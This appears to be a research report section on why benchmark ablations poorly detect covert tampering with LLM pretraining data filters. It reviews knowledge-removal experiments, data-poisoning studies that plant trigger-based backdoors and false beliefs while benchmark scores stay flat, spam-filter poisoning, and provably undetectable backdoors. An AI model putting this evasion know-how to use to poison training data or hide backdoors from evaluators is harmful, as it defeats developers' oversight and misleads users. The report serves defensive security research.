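Averaging over more seeds reduces training noise, but slowly. If the average score has a standard deviation of 0.25 points across seeds, as in the 3-billion-parameter example, a developer would need about 3,200 runs per filter to detect a change of 0.0175 points with 80% power on a fixed set of questions. If each run took as many GPU hours as the average run by Penedo and colleagues, the runs for both filters would take over 7 million GPU hours. If the standard deviation were only 0.1 points, about 500 runs per filter would be enough. Both figures are rough, because a standard deviation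 estimated from three runs is very uncertain, but either number of runs would be too expensive in practice.

Larger models learn more rare facts, so the loss on the five questions might be bigger. Scale can also make broad differences clearer. Allen-Zhu found in preliminary results that some differences between model designs became easy to see with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. But scale doesn't change the share of benchmark questions that depend on the class. At the limit of 0.05 points, the developer would still need 15 million questions without pairing, and each run would cost more.

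A model that writes out its answers may also answer the same question differently each time. Sampling several answers per question reduces that part of the noise. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, it removes at most two-thirds of the variance, which would cut the number of questions needed from 120 million to about 40 million at best.

Adding benchmarks can make the effect harder to detect. If the developer adds 30,000 questions and none concerns the software, the change in the average shrinks to a quarter of its former size, while the standard error only halves. If the new questions concern the class as often as the old ones did, the ratio of the change to its standard error improves, but only with the square root of the number of questions.

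Splitting the average into topics seems like the natural solution, and it works if a topic matches the class. The table compares four ways of scoring the same two models, with separate questions for each model:

| Questions in the score | Questions that depend on the class | Change (points) | Standard error (points) | Change ÷ standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000, the whole benchmark | 5 | 0.0175 | 0.69 | 0.025 |
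| 40,000, with other benchmarks added | 5 | 0.0044 | 0.35 | 0.013 |
| 500, all on software | 5 | 0.35 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 100, all on the target class | 100 | 35 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Detecting the change with 80% power requires a ratio of 2.8 in the last column. The general software score is better than the whole average but still far too weak, because 495 of its 500 questions have nothing to do with the missing pages. By the same approximation, about 28 questions written specifically about the class would be enough.

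No standard benchmark is likely to have 28 questions about an obscure program, so somebody has to suspect that program and write them. A developer who tests many topics also has to allow for false alarms. At the 5% level, 100 unaffected topics would produce about five significant differences by chance. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 100, which raises the requirement to about 65 questions per topic. Writing that many is still manageable for any topic the developer has thought of.

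### What an ablation does establish

An ablation can show that a filter improves models on average and that nobody has sabotaged it in a way that makes them worse overall. Even these conclusions depend on the number of test questions. If Penedo and colleagues scored FineWeb-Edu on 1,000 questions per benchmark, as in their other ablations, the 11-point gain on ARC is about five standard errors and the 4-point gain on MMLU a little under two. Comparing the models question by question would raise both figures, and the two gains together are stronger evidence than either alone.

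A benchmark average covers only the tests the developer chose. The *Gaperon* team designed its filter to favor well-written text rather than educational value. Its main models lagged behind most others of their size on benchmarks, but a language model acting as judge tended to prefer their writing. Judged by its benchmark average, the filter would look like a partial failure, although it did roughly what its designers wanted.

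An ablation also limits how much a tampered filter could have removed without being detected. On 10,000 questions, with a 35-point loss on each affected question, the minimum detectable effect of 1.9 points corresponds to about 550 affected questions. If both models answer the same questions and exactly one of them is right on 10% of those questions, the minimum falls to about 0.9 points, or 250 affected questions. These figures ignore training noise, so the real limits are somewhat higher. If someone altered a filter to discard most pages on biology or American history, an ablation against the untampered filter would have a good chance of detecting it.

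## Experiments in which a narrow change to the data left benchmarks flat

The dilution arithmetic implies that a model can lose a small subject, or pick up a planted habit, while its benchmark average barely changes. Researchers have tested both effects, though apparently never with a secretly altered filter. Safety teams have built filters that openly remove one subject, then checked what else the model lost. Security teams have mixed harmful text into training data, which shows what could happen if an altered filter let such text through.

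### Removing biothreat knowledge

The most thorough removal experiment is *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that trains and studies open models, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. As a stand-in, they measured "biothreat proxy knowledge", which is biology relevant to such weapons but harmless in itself. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, covers this knowledge.

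Their filter has two stages. The first is a list of 6,178 technical terms, pruned from a longer list that a large language model extracted from 15,231 papers experts had labelled as threat-related. Any document that contains two or more of the terms goes to the second stage, a BERT-family classifier that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier estimates the probability that the document belongs to the unwanted subject, and the filter drops the document if that probability is above 0.0105. Filtering all the data added less than 1% to the computation that training required.

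The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion, which they call the annealing phase, had a larger share of science and instructions. For the two filtered models they studied most, the web text was filtered with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. These two models differ only in the annealing phase, where the data for one was filtered with the keyword list alone and the data for the other with both stages. Because filtering leaves less text, the filtered models were trained twice on a small part of theirs to reach 550 billion tokens.

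The table gives the accuracy of the unfiltered model and of all four combinations of filters, in percent:

| Filter on web text | Filter on annealing text | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
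| Keywords | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 48.9 | 56.2 |

Guessing would give 25% on either biothreat test. In the *cloze* version, the model doesn't see the four answers side by side. Each answer is scored separately, and the one to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. The filtered models score at chance on this version. The fall from 36.3% to 24.4% on 1,076 questions is about six standard errors, so it is not due to the particular questions sampled.

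The four general tests are MMLU, LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a situation). Their average fell by half a point for one filtered model and rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points for the other three. The rises probably mean little, because they come mostly from LAMBADA, and another table in the paper gives a LAMBADA score of 51.9% rather than 47.1% for what appears to be the same unfiltered model. With that table's scores, the largest gain shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5.

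Among the general benchmarks, only the MMLU result might have made a developer suspicious. The two models with a keyword-only annealing filter scored 1.7 and 1.8 points below the unfiltered model. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the sampling error of such a difference is about 0.6 points, and the drop is nearly three times that. But the unfiltered model's own MMLU score differs by 0.8 points between the two tables, and the comparison seems to use only one model per filter, so training noise is unmeasured. A developer could reasonably have attributed the drop to chance, especially since the overall average was so close to the unfiltered model's.

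The keyword list is also imprecise. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. So the filtered models probably also lost a good deal of harmless biology, which barely shows in the general average. In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, the team said they were surprised by how little the filter affected unrelated knowledge, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

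Even a test on the right subject can understate a loss. The full WMDP-Bio test has 1,273 questions, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. Three language models shown only the answer choices all got the same 405 questions right. On the full test, the two main filtered models still scored 40% and 41%, compared with 53% for the unfiltered model, which looks like a partial loss. The table's multiple-choice column leaves out those 405 questions, but the loss looks close to total only in the cloze column, where models can't compare answers.

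The team also checked whether less practice with multiple-choice questions explained the filtered model's lower score on the biothreat test. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on 98,764 practice documents. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

### Weapons knowledge and medicine

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, which aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored every document for harmfulness, and the pipeline dropped documents above a threshold. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both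 models trained on the same number of documents.

At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Since guessing gives 25%, the model's accuracy above chance fell by a third. Tests of prose, code, mathematics, MMLU and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions showed no significant drop, although the mathematics results were noisy. The post doesn't give the share of documents removed, so the filter's strength is hard to compare with that of the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*.

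The loss here was only 2.9 points on a test of the subject the filter targeted, so a partial removal can have a modest effect even on a directly relevant test. If that test were one of 20 with equal weight in a benchmark average, the average would fall by about 0.15 points.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy did not predict how the filter would affect the trained model. They compared several classifiers on labelled test documents. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Yet when they added the prompted classifier as a second step after the small one, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too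 much from real training text. Nobody had tampered with this filter, but for tampered filters too, a good F1 score on one set of documents is weak evidence of how the filter treats documents of another kind.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content from training data. They chose medicine because their models were too small to have measurable knowledge of truly dangerous subjects. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared two ways of filtering. One drops whole documents. The other keeps every document but marks individual medical tokens, then either replaces them with a placeholder or keeps them as input without training the model to predict them.

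The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored around chance on two medical exams, one drawn from Indian entrance tests and the other from the US licensing exam. Scores on the parts of MMLU outside biology and medicine showed no noticeable loss, though token filtering lowered the biology score slightly. The models with token filtering also gave much worse written answers to common health questions. The paper's text reports that these were 10 times less correct, and a figure caption gives up to 20 times. A reader who didn't know the subject might not notice some of the errors. One model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another gave a fluent but false answer about dry lips.

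The effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford worked out how much less training computation would make an unfiltered model predict medical text equally badly. At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the medical tokens was equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of about 7,000, and dropping whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. Both losses are large, but the document filter is the better guide to tampering with filters like FineWeb-Edu, which keep or drop whole pages.

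Their early experiments also show a limit of small ablation runs. Even unfiltered models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters knew too little for the medical exams to show whether filtering had worked. The 1.8-billion-parameter models also did poorly when trained on ordinary FineWeb instead of the educational subset. Penedo and colleagues' ablation models were about this size, so they would very probably be guessing on questions about one obscure program.

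### What carries over to covert removal

The altered filter in the running example removes one of every 100,000 documents from the training set. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* removed about one in 12, a share 8,400 times as large, and the average of the general tests fell by at most half a point. A much smaller and more precise removal seems unlikely to lower the average more.

These experiments also show that the tools for such a removal already exist and take little compute to build. Rathi and Radford built their document classifier much like the FineWeb-Edu classifier, by fitting a simple layer on top of a frozen text model. It separated medical from other documents with an F1 score of 0.94 on web text. That supports the earlier guess that a layer of this kind can score a topic differently if the underlying model already distinguishes it. But medicine is a huge topic, and the 20,000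 pages about one program might be much harder to pick out.

A covertly altered filter would not come with replacement text. *Deep Ignorance* made up for the removed text by having its models reread some documents, and Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool. Without replacement text, a model that trains on 8% less data would probably be slightly worse at everything, and that could show up in an average. If the filter removes only 10,000 documents out of a billion, the lack of replacement text doesn't matter.

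A bigger difference is that the researchers could find the loss. They had chosen the subject themselves, which someone looking for an unknown alteration cannot do, and a test for it already existed. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, according to the developers' estimate cited in *Deep Ignorance*, and the researchers still had to remove a third of the biology questions to get a clean result.

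It is less certain how much a model would forget if the removed class were tiny, partly because the model can also learn about the class from other documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French although its training data was in English, apparently from stray French phrases in English pages. When they randomly flipped a small share of their own filter's labels, the filter became much less effective. In the running example, forum posts or news articles that only mention the program would still reach the model, and may be enough for it to answer simple questions. The tampering would then have less effect but be no easier to detect.

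*Deep Ignorance* trained one model that comes a little closer to this case. Its filter used the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 and removed only 0.94% of the web documents, still almost a thousand times the share in the running example. The paper's table comparing filters leaves this model out. A result for it would help show how quickly the loss of knowledge shrinks as a filter becomes more selective.

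The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of content. Filtering worked for biothreat knowledge, but other groups got mixed results when they filtered out toxic text, and models trained on less of it were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. The team hypothesizes that models learn precise facts from a small set of documents but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from text of every sort, though they did not test this directly. If that's right, altering a filter to drop certain documents could make a model ignorant of a particular program or historical event, but would be much less likely to change its general manner.

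A model can also look competent because of what is in its prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biothreat questions, close to the unfiltered model, when the prompt included a passage with the answer, but did poorly without it. A developer who evaluates an assistant with web search might therefore see no gap between filtered and unfiltered models, and would learn of it only when the search fails or the user works offline.

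### Planted documents and ordinary behaviour

To study tampering that makes a filter admit certain documents, researchers place those documents directly in the training data. The model then trains on the same data it would train on if an altered filter had let them through.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is the study with the largest models. Its 72 main training runs covered four model sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, three numbers of planted documents (100, 250 and 500) and three seeds for each setting. The planted documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the continuations, a measure of how improbable text looks. A rise of 50 in perplexity meant the text was visibly degraded.

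With 250 planted documents, the rise was over 200 at the end of training for every size of model. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 without weakening the effect, so the researchers conclude that the number of documents matters, and not their share. (Their count works out at 1,680 tokens per document, more than the 1,150 that Banerjee and Aarne assumed.)

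In the running example, the training set has about a trillion tokens, and 250 such documents would make up 0.00004% of it. That is about a quarter of the smallest share in the experiment, so this case falls a little outside the range tested. If the finding still holds there, a model trained on the full set would probably learn the behaviour.

An ablation model probably would not show the hidden behaviour. A 28-billion-token sample of that training set would contain about 7 of the 250 documents, far fewer than the number that had any effect. Even a developer who knew the exact trigger could try it on the ablation model and see nothing wrong. The behaviour would appear only in the final model, which is the most expensive one and the last one that anyone tests.

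There is less evidence on standard benchmarks than for the headline result. For the models trained from scratch, the researchers checked ordinary behaviour by measuring the perplexity of text written without the trigger. They report standard benchmark scores for a different experiment, in which they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Models fine-tuned with and without planted data scored about the same. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

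The researchers also tested how precise a trigger is. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and continued training it with planted text that made it switch from English to German after the trigger. The model kept writing English after phrases that closely resembled the trigger, so a developer who happened to try a similar phrase would not discover the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour, at a speed that depended on how the planted text had been mixed in. The researchers did not find out whether the behaviour would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant.

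Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. They then trained them on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, as developers of chat assistants do. They planted four behaviours in separate models. Three used a trigger and made the model write gibberish, repeat the private contents of the prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change the model's opinions or beliefs.

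Three of the four behaviours survived. After the trigger, some models wrote gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, and models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack. Compliance with harmful requests did not survive. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often making them incoherent, but a safety classifier detected no consistent increase in harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues note that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

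Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish behaviour were indistinguishable from clean ones. This comparison again used perplexity, here the share of answers that were gibberish. A model could pass that check and still have become somewhat worse at, say, arithmetic, so the result is weaker evidence than a set of benchmark scores would be. A general decline would still be surprising, given how few documents were involved.

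The fourth behaviour is closest to a natural target class. The researchers wrote chats about 100 comparisons, half between products and half between facts, in which the assistant always took the same side of a given comparison. On differently worded questions held back for testing, the trained models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California. Anyone who asks such a question gets the altered answer, so a developer who thought to ask it would see the error at once. A benchmark average would still barely change, because so few of its questions would be affected.

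The researchers used 100 million tokens of planted text for this result, or 0.1% of 100 billion. That was much more than they needed for the gibberish behaviour, which survived at 0.001%. They tried smaller amounts only for the gibberish, so we don't know from their work how few documents it would take to shift a belief lastingly.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a public training dataset, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but on the standard public benchmarks for medical models, they matched models trained on clean data.

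This is the most direct evidence that benchmarks can miss planted text, because the benchmarks covered the same field as the text. A developer who suspected a problem with the model's medical knowledge and ran the usual medical tests would still have found nothing. The share of planted text, 0.001% of the training set, is also realistic for a tampered filter. In the running example, that is about 10,000 pages, the same number that the altered filter removes from the target class.

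### What an unaltered filter would have stopped

Real training pipelines filter the raw corpus, and those filters would have caught some of this text. A quality filter would probably rate the gibberish documents as low quality, since it exists to reject such text, just as NVIDIA's classifier did with all the crafted documents in *Winter Soldier*. Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters might also catch the gibberish, and that toxicity filters might catch some of the documents about harmful requests. They are more pessimistic about the other two behaviours, because the chats that repeat a prompt or compare two products are in ordinary English and have none of the flaws that common filters look for. They also note that the developers of OLMo, an open language model, did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity, so whether a document is filtered can depend on its source as well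 as its content.

These are expectations, since they did not run any filters on their documents. They were mostly thinking of rule-based filters, and a classifier such as FineWeb-Edu's is stricter, discarding about nine pages in ten. It probably wouldn't rate a short made-up chat about printers as educational. An attacker could disguise the chat as a better page, and the effect of rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia suggests that this would sometimes work, but it would take effort and many documents would still be discarded.

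An altered filter removes this obstacle for the planted text only. It would still reject spam, gibberish and toxic pages at the usual rate, so the developer would have no reason to think it had stopped working. The *Winter Soldier* result would then be falsely reassuring, because it holds only if the classifier that rated the documents is the one its publisher meant to release.

The visibility of the extra documents depends on what the planted text is meant to achieve. In the running example, admitting 250 documents barely moved the keep rate. Admitting 10,000 pages, the same share that Alber and colleagues planted, would raise it from 10% to 10.0001%. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1% to change beliefs, which here would be about a million pages and would raise the rate to 10.01%. A developer who logs the rate to two decimal places could see that last change, provided that the raw corpus had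 stayed the same between the two runs.

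## Why an average gives little assurance when an adversary picks the target

When an ablation shows no drop in the benchmark average, a developer is likely to conclude that the filter is sound. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The model trained with the suspect filter scores as well, within noise, as a model trained with a sound one.
2. A faulty filter would have cost the model some knowledge or skill.
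3. The benchmark has questions about whatever the model lost, roughly in proportion to the size of the loss.
4. The resulting drop would be large enough to stand out from the noise.

The ablation supports only the claim that the scores match. As the noise calculation showed, a drop stands out on a 10,000-question benchmark only if the fault causes several hundred more wrong answers. A filter can let planted documents through without reducing the model's knowledge at all.

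The easiest premise to overlook is that faults occur independently of what the benchmark tests. Factory inspection relies on the same assumption. An inspector who tests 100 light bulbs out of 10,000 learns something about the other 9,900 because whatever spoils bulbs doesn't depend on which ones the inspector picks. But a saboteur who knows which 100 will be tested can break all the others without affecting the test results.

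The assumption roughly holds for accidents. A mistyped threshold or a corrupted weights file affects pages on all kinds of subjects. Suppose an accident makes a model lose its knowledge of a random 10% of subjects. About 1,000 of the 10,000 questions would depend on those subjects, and a 35-point loss on each would lower the average by 3.5 points, well above the minimum detectable effect of 1.9 points.

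It is only roughly true because developers tune their filters on the same benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues, for example, chose the threshold of 3 by comparing benchmark scores. This tuning fixes faults that lower those scores but misses faults in untested subjects. Some faults even raise the scores, such as the DCLM classifier's tendency to rank benchmark text very high, which the *Gaperon* team found.

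The assumption fails when the change is deliberate. MMLU and ARC are public, so an attacker can look up their questions and choose a class that none of them depend on. Keeping the questions private would stop an attacker from deliberately avoiding them, but averaging would still dilute the effect on any questions that did depend on the class.

### How much a passed test should change the developer's mind

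Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of tampering after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if tampered ÷ chance of this result if clean)

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with the filter, or odds of 1 to 99. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has good data on how often tampering happens. The filter passes if the ablation shows no significant difference. At the 5% significance level, a clean filter passes 95% of the time.

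Let a narrowly altered filter pass 94.9% of the time. This is generous to the test, because for the software pages the earlier calculation gives 94.99%. The probability of tampering after a pass is then

(0.01 × 0.949) / (0.01 × 0.949 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.999%

After paying for two training runs, the developer is as unsure as before. If the developer feared only broad sabotage, which would pass just 5% of the time, the same calculation with 0.05 in place of 0.949 would give 0.053%, about one-nineteenth of the starting probability.

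| Kind of tampering the developer fears | Chance of a pass | Probability before the test | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow change | 94.9% | 1% | 0.999% | 1.02% |
| Broad sabotage | 5% | 1% | 0.053% | 16% |

A failed test is just as uninformative about a narrow change, because nearly all the failures are false alarms.

Repeating the test adds little assurance against a narrow change. Each independent pass divides the odds of broad sabotage by 19, but halving the odds of the narrow change would take about 660 independent passes, each with fresh questions and newly trained models. If no question touches the target class, models are equally likely to pass with or without the tampering, so repeated passes don't change the odds.

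A developer who doesn't separate the two kinds of tampering can be misled by a drop in their combined probability. Suppose the 1% consists of 0.5% for broad sabotage and 0.5% for a narrow change. After a pass, the total falls to about 0.53%, but about 95% of that is the narrow kind, whose own probability is still about 0.5%. An attacker who knows that developers run ablations has a reason to avoid broad damage, so the initial 0.5% for broad sabotage was probably too high, in which case the test mostly rules out something that was already unlikely.

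### A spam filter that hid chosen emails

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues ran into this problem in 2008 on a much smaller filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they attacked SpamBayes, which had over 700,000 downloads. Their attack is one of the earliest close parallels to tampering with a data filter, though the paper cites attacks from 2006 on systems that learn to block computer worms.

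SpamBayes learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. It gives each word a score that rises with the word's frequency in spam relative to legitimate mail, then combines the scores of up to 150 words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or below, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

The researchers assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives. The attacker can send emails that end up in the training set, but can write only the body of each one. The organisation correctly labels these emails as spam, but training on them raises the spam scores of the words they contain, so legitimate mail that uses those words starts to look like spam.

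In the *dictionary attack*, each attack email contains a huge vocabulary, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With a training set of 10,000 emails, adding 101 such emails made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, which anyone using it would notice.

The *focused attack* targets one legitimate message. In the researchers' example, a company wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer, so it sends spam that shares words with the expected bid. In the same group's taxonomy, this is a targeted availability attack.

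They tested it on 5,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email archive. They picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and varied how many of a target's words the attacker could guess. When the attacker used 300 emails and guessed 30% of the words, the filter's decision changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target in 32% of cases. The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so the attack's actual size is a little uncertain.

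The scores of words in the attack emails typically rose a lot, while the scores of other words fell slightly. The attack should therefore have had little effect on most other mail, but the paper doesn't report the filter's accuracy on other mail after a focused attack.

Nelson and colleagues then tried to defend the filter with a method called Reject On Negative Impact, which runs a small ablation for every email that might enter the training set. They trained the filter on a random sample of 20 messages, with and without that email, and counted the errors on 50 other messages. They averaged the results over five such samples and rejected the email if adding it made the filter clearly worse.

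The defence caught every dictionary attack email and raised no false alarms when the researchers tried it on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the attack, 15 times each. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cut-off between the two figures separated the two groups.

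The same defence could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, so training on the attack emails may cause no errors on the mail the defender already has. The experiments were small and preliminary. A larger sample would measure the average effect more precisely, but it still wouldn't include the targeted email.

The team's other defence adjusted the two cut-offs to fit the current scores. It relied on the order of the scores staying mostly intact, since the dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. Afterwards, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure". The researchers tested this defence only against the dictionary attack. A focused attack moves one message's score past the others, so changing the cut-offs for all mail is unlikely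 to undo it.

### A defence that knows the target

If the defence failed because it measured average accuracy, an obvious fix is to measure the effect on the target instead. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) built this version and tested it against their own attack.

The attacker adds a few slightly modified examples to a classifier's training data to make the classifier misjudge one chosen item. The attacker first discards any modified example that would noticeably harm the classifier's other decisions, so the examples that remain have already passed the defender's accuracy test.

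The researchers applied it to four tasks: recognising images, detecting malicious Android apps, predicting from Twitter posts and public databases which software flaws criminals would exploit, and predicting which organisations would suffer a data breach. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the classifier, so the success rates are upper limits.

The target-aware defence starts with an item that the classifier got wrong and its correct label. It trains many small classifiers that get the item right, then adds one training example at a time and rejects any example that too often tips the item to the wrong label. The table gives the results, with the classifier's overall performance as a fraction of its value before the attack:

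| Task | Attacks that succeeded | Performance after the attack | Fixed by the original defence | Fixed by the target-aware defence | Performance after the target-aware defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 70% | 0.97 | Too costly to run | Too costly to run | – |
| Android malware | 50% | 0.99 | 0% | 15% | 0.98 |
| Software flaws | 6% | 1.00 | 0% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Data breaches | 34% | 0.98 | Ran out of time | 20% | 0.96 |

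The original defence fixed nothing in the two tasks where it ran. Using knowledge of the target helped but still left most of the attacks in place, and the best result reduced the classifier's performance by a third. The tampered examples do their damage together, but both defences evaluate them one at a time. Rejecting examples more readily caught more of the tampered ones but also removed more honest data. Both defences train several classifiers for every training example, which required too much computation for the image-recognition neural network.

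Such attacks can also fail. In the task with the 6% success rate, the attacker could influence only the features that came from Twitter, and the researchers suggest that limiting what an outsider can change may protect better than either defence.

The target-aware defence also needs an item already known to be misjudged, which a developer checking a data filter usually doesn't have. It is useful for repairs after somebody complains that pages about a particular program are missing, but before that the developer doesn't know which pages to check.

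### Two reasons to trust the average anyway

Banerjee and Aarne define sabotage as reducing a model's performance, by which they mean making it less intelligent, less capable of acting on its own or less efficient. They say this is "relatively straightforward to detect through performance monitoring and capability benchmarks". They are right about damage that broad. As in the Bayes example, if broad sabotage passes only 5% of the time, a pass is strong evidence against it.

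A benchmark shows that a model has lost a subject only if it has questions on that subject. The removal experiments showed that general scores can stay level while scores on the targeted subject fall to chance. Banerjee and Aarne consider a broad political bias easy to find because evaluators can question the model repeatedly on politically sensitive topics. That works because evaluators know in advance which topics are sensitive, but they have no such list for finding a narrow gap in a model's knowledge.

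Banerjee and Aarne make a similar argument about altered weights. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise sharply raises the model's error compared with earlier saved versions. Both changes are indiscriminate. When Kurita and colleagues altered weights with a particular input in mind, the sentiment classifier's ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Banerjee and Aarne do treat planted triggers as a separate and harder problem. They warn that the triggered behaviour can stay dormant during evaluation, and they consider output tests alone inadequate for finding it.

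The other argument for trusting the average is that a change too small to measure is too small to matter. On this view, if the average falls by 0.0175 points, users lose 0.0175 points' worth of help, and no sensible developer would spend money to recover it.

This is a good argument about accidental errors. Unaltered filters misjudge plenty of pages and still produce useful datasets, and a developer who tried to investigate every small group of misjudged pages would never finish. Even some deliberate changes to a filter would do no harm, for instance if the model learned the same facts from pages the filter kept.

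An average gives every question the same weight, but the harm from a wrong answer depends on what someone does with it. In the SpamBayes example, a filter that loses one email in 5,000 is 99.98% accurate, but if that email is the competitor's bid, the customer may sign the wrong contract. An email lost by accident would usually be unimportant. An attacker will choose one whose loss does enough damage to justify the effort, so the drop in the average no longer indicates how much harm the tampering does.

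When a model has many users, even a tiny drop in average accuracy can mean many more wrong answers. Suppose people ask a model 100 million questions a day, and one in 100,000 concerns the obscure software. If accuracy on those 1,000 questions falls by 35 points, the model gives 350 more wrong answers a day, all to users of the same program. Accuracy over all questions falls by 0.00035 points.

Planted behaviour can matter even if its trigger is rare in ordinary use, because the attacker can supply the trigger whenever it is useful. An attack doesn't even need a trigger, as the medical study by Alber and colleagues showed.

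### A limit on what any test can find

Some tests detect tampering better than an average score does, but for some kinds of tampering, there is a mathematical limit on what any test can detect by only feeding documents to a filter and looking at the results. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), using ideas from cryptography.

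In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could return a classifier that works well on every application the bank tries, but approves any loan if the applicant changes a few digits in a secret way. The theory describes this with two procedures. The first produces the altered classifier and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that it gets the opposite decision. The alteration is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish the altered classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

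The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can see:

- *White-box*: the tester has the complete classifier, including all its weights.
- *Black-box*: the tester can submit any inputs and see the outputs, but can't look inside.
- *Statistic-access*: the tester sees only averages over ordinary data, such as the average error, and the averages for the two classifiers differ by at most a small amount ε.

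A developer who relies on average accuracy sees only a summary statistic, so an adversary can hide tampering from them without cryptography. In the running example, the two filters' average accuracy over the corpus differs by at most one part in a million. A benchmark average for a model trained on the filtered data reflects the change even less directly.

The main theorem covers the much stronger black-box tester. It assumes that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of cryptography depends on it. Under that assumption, for every training procedure there is a way to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor.

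The proof uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The altered classifier behaves like the original except when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, in which case the signer decides the output. To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, even with the original available for comparison.

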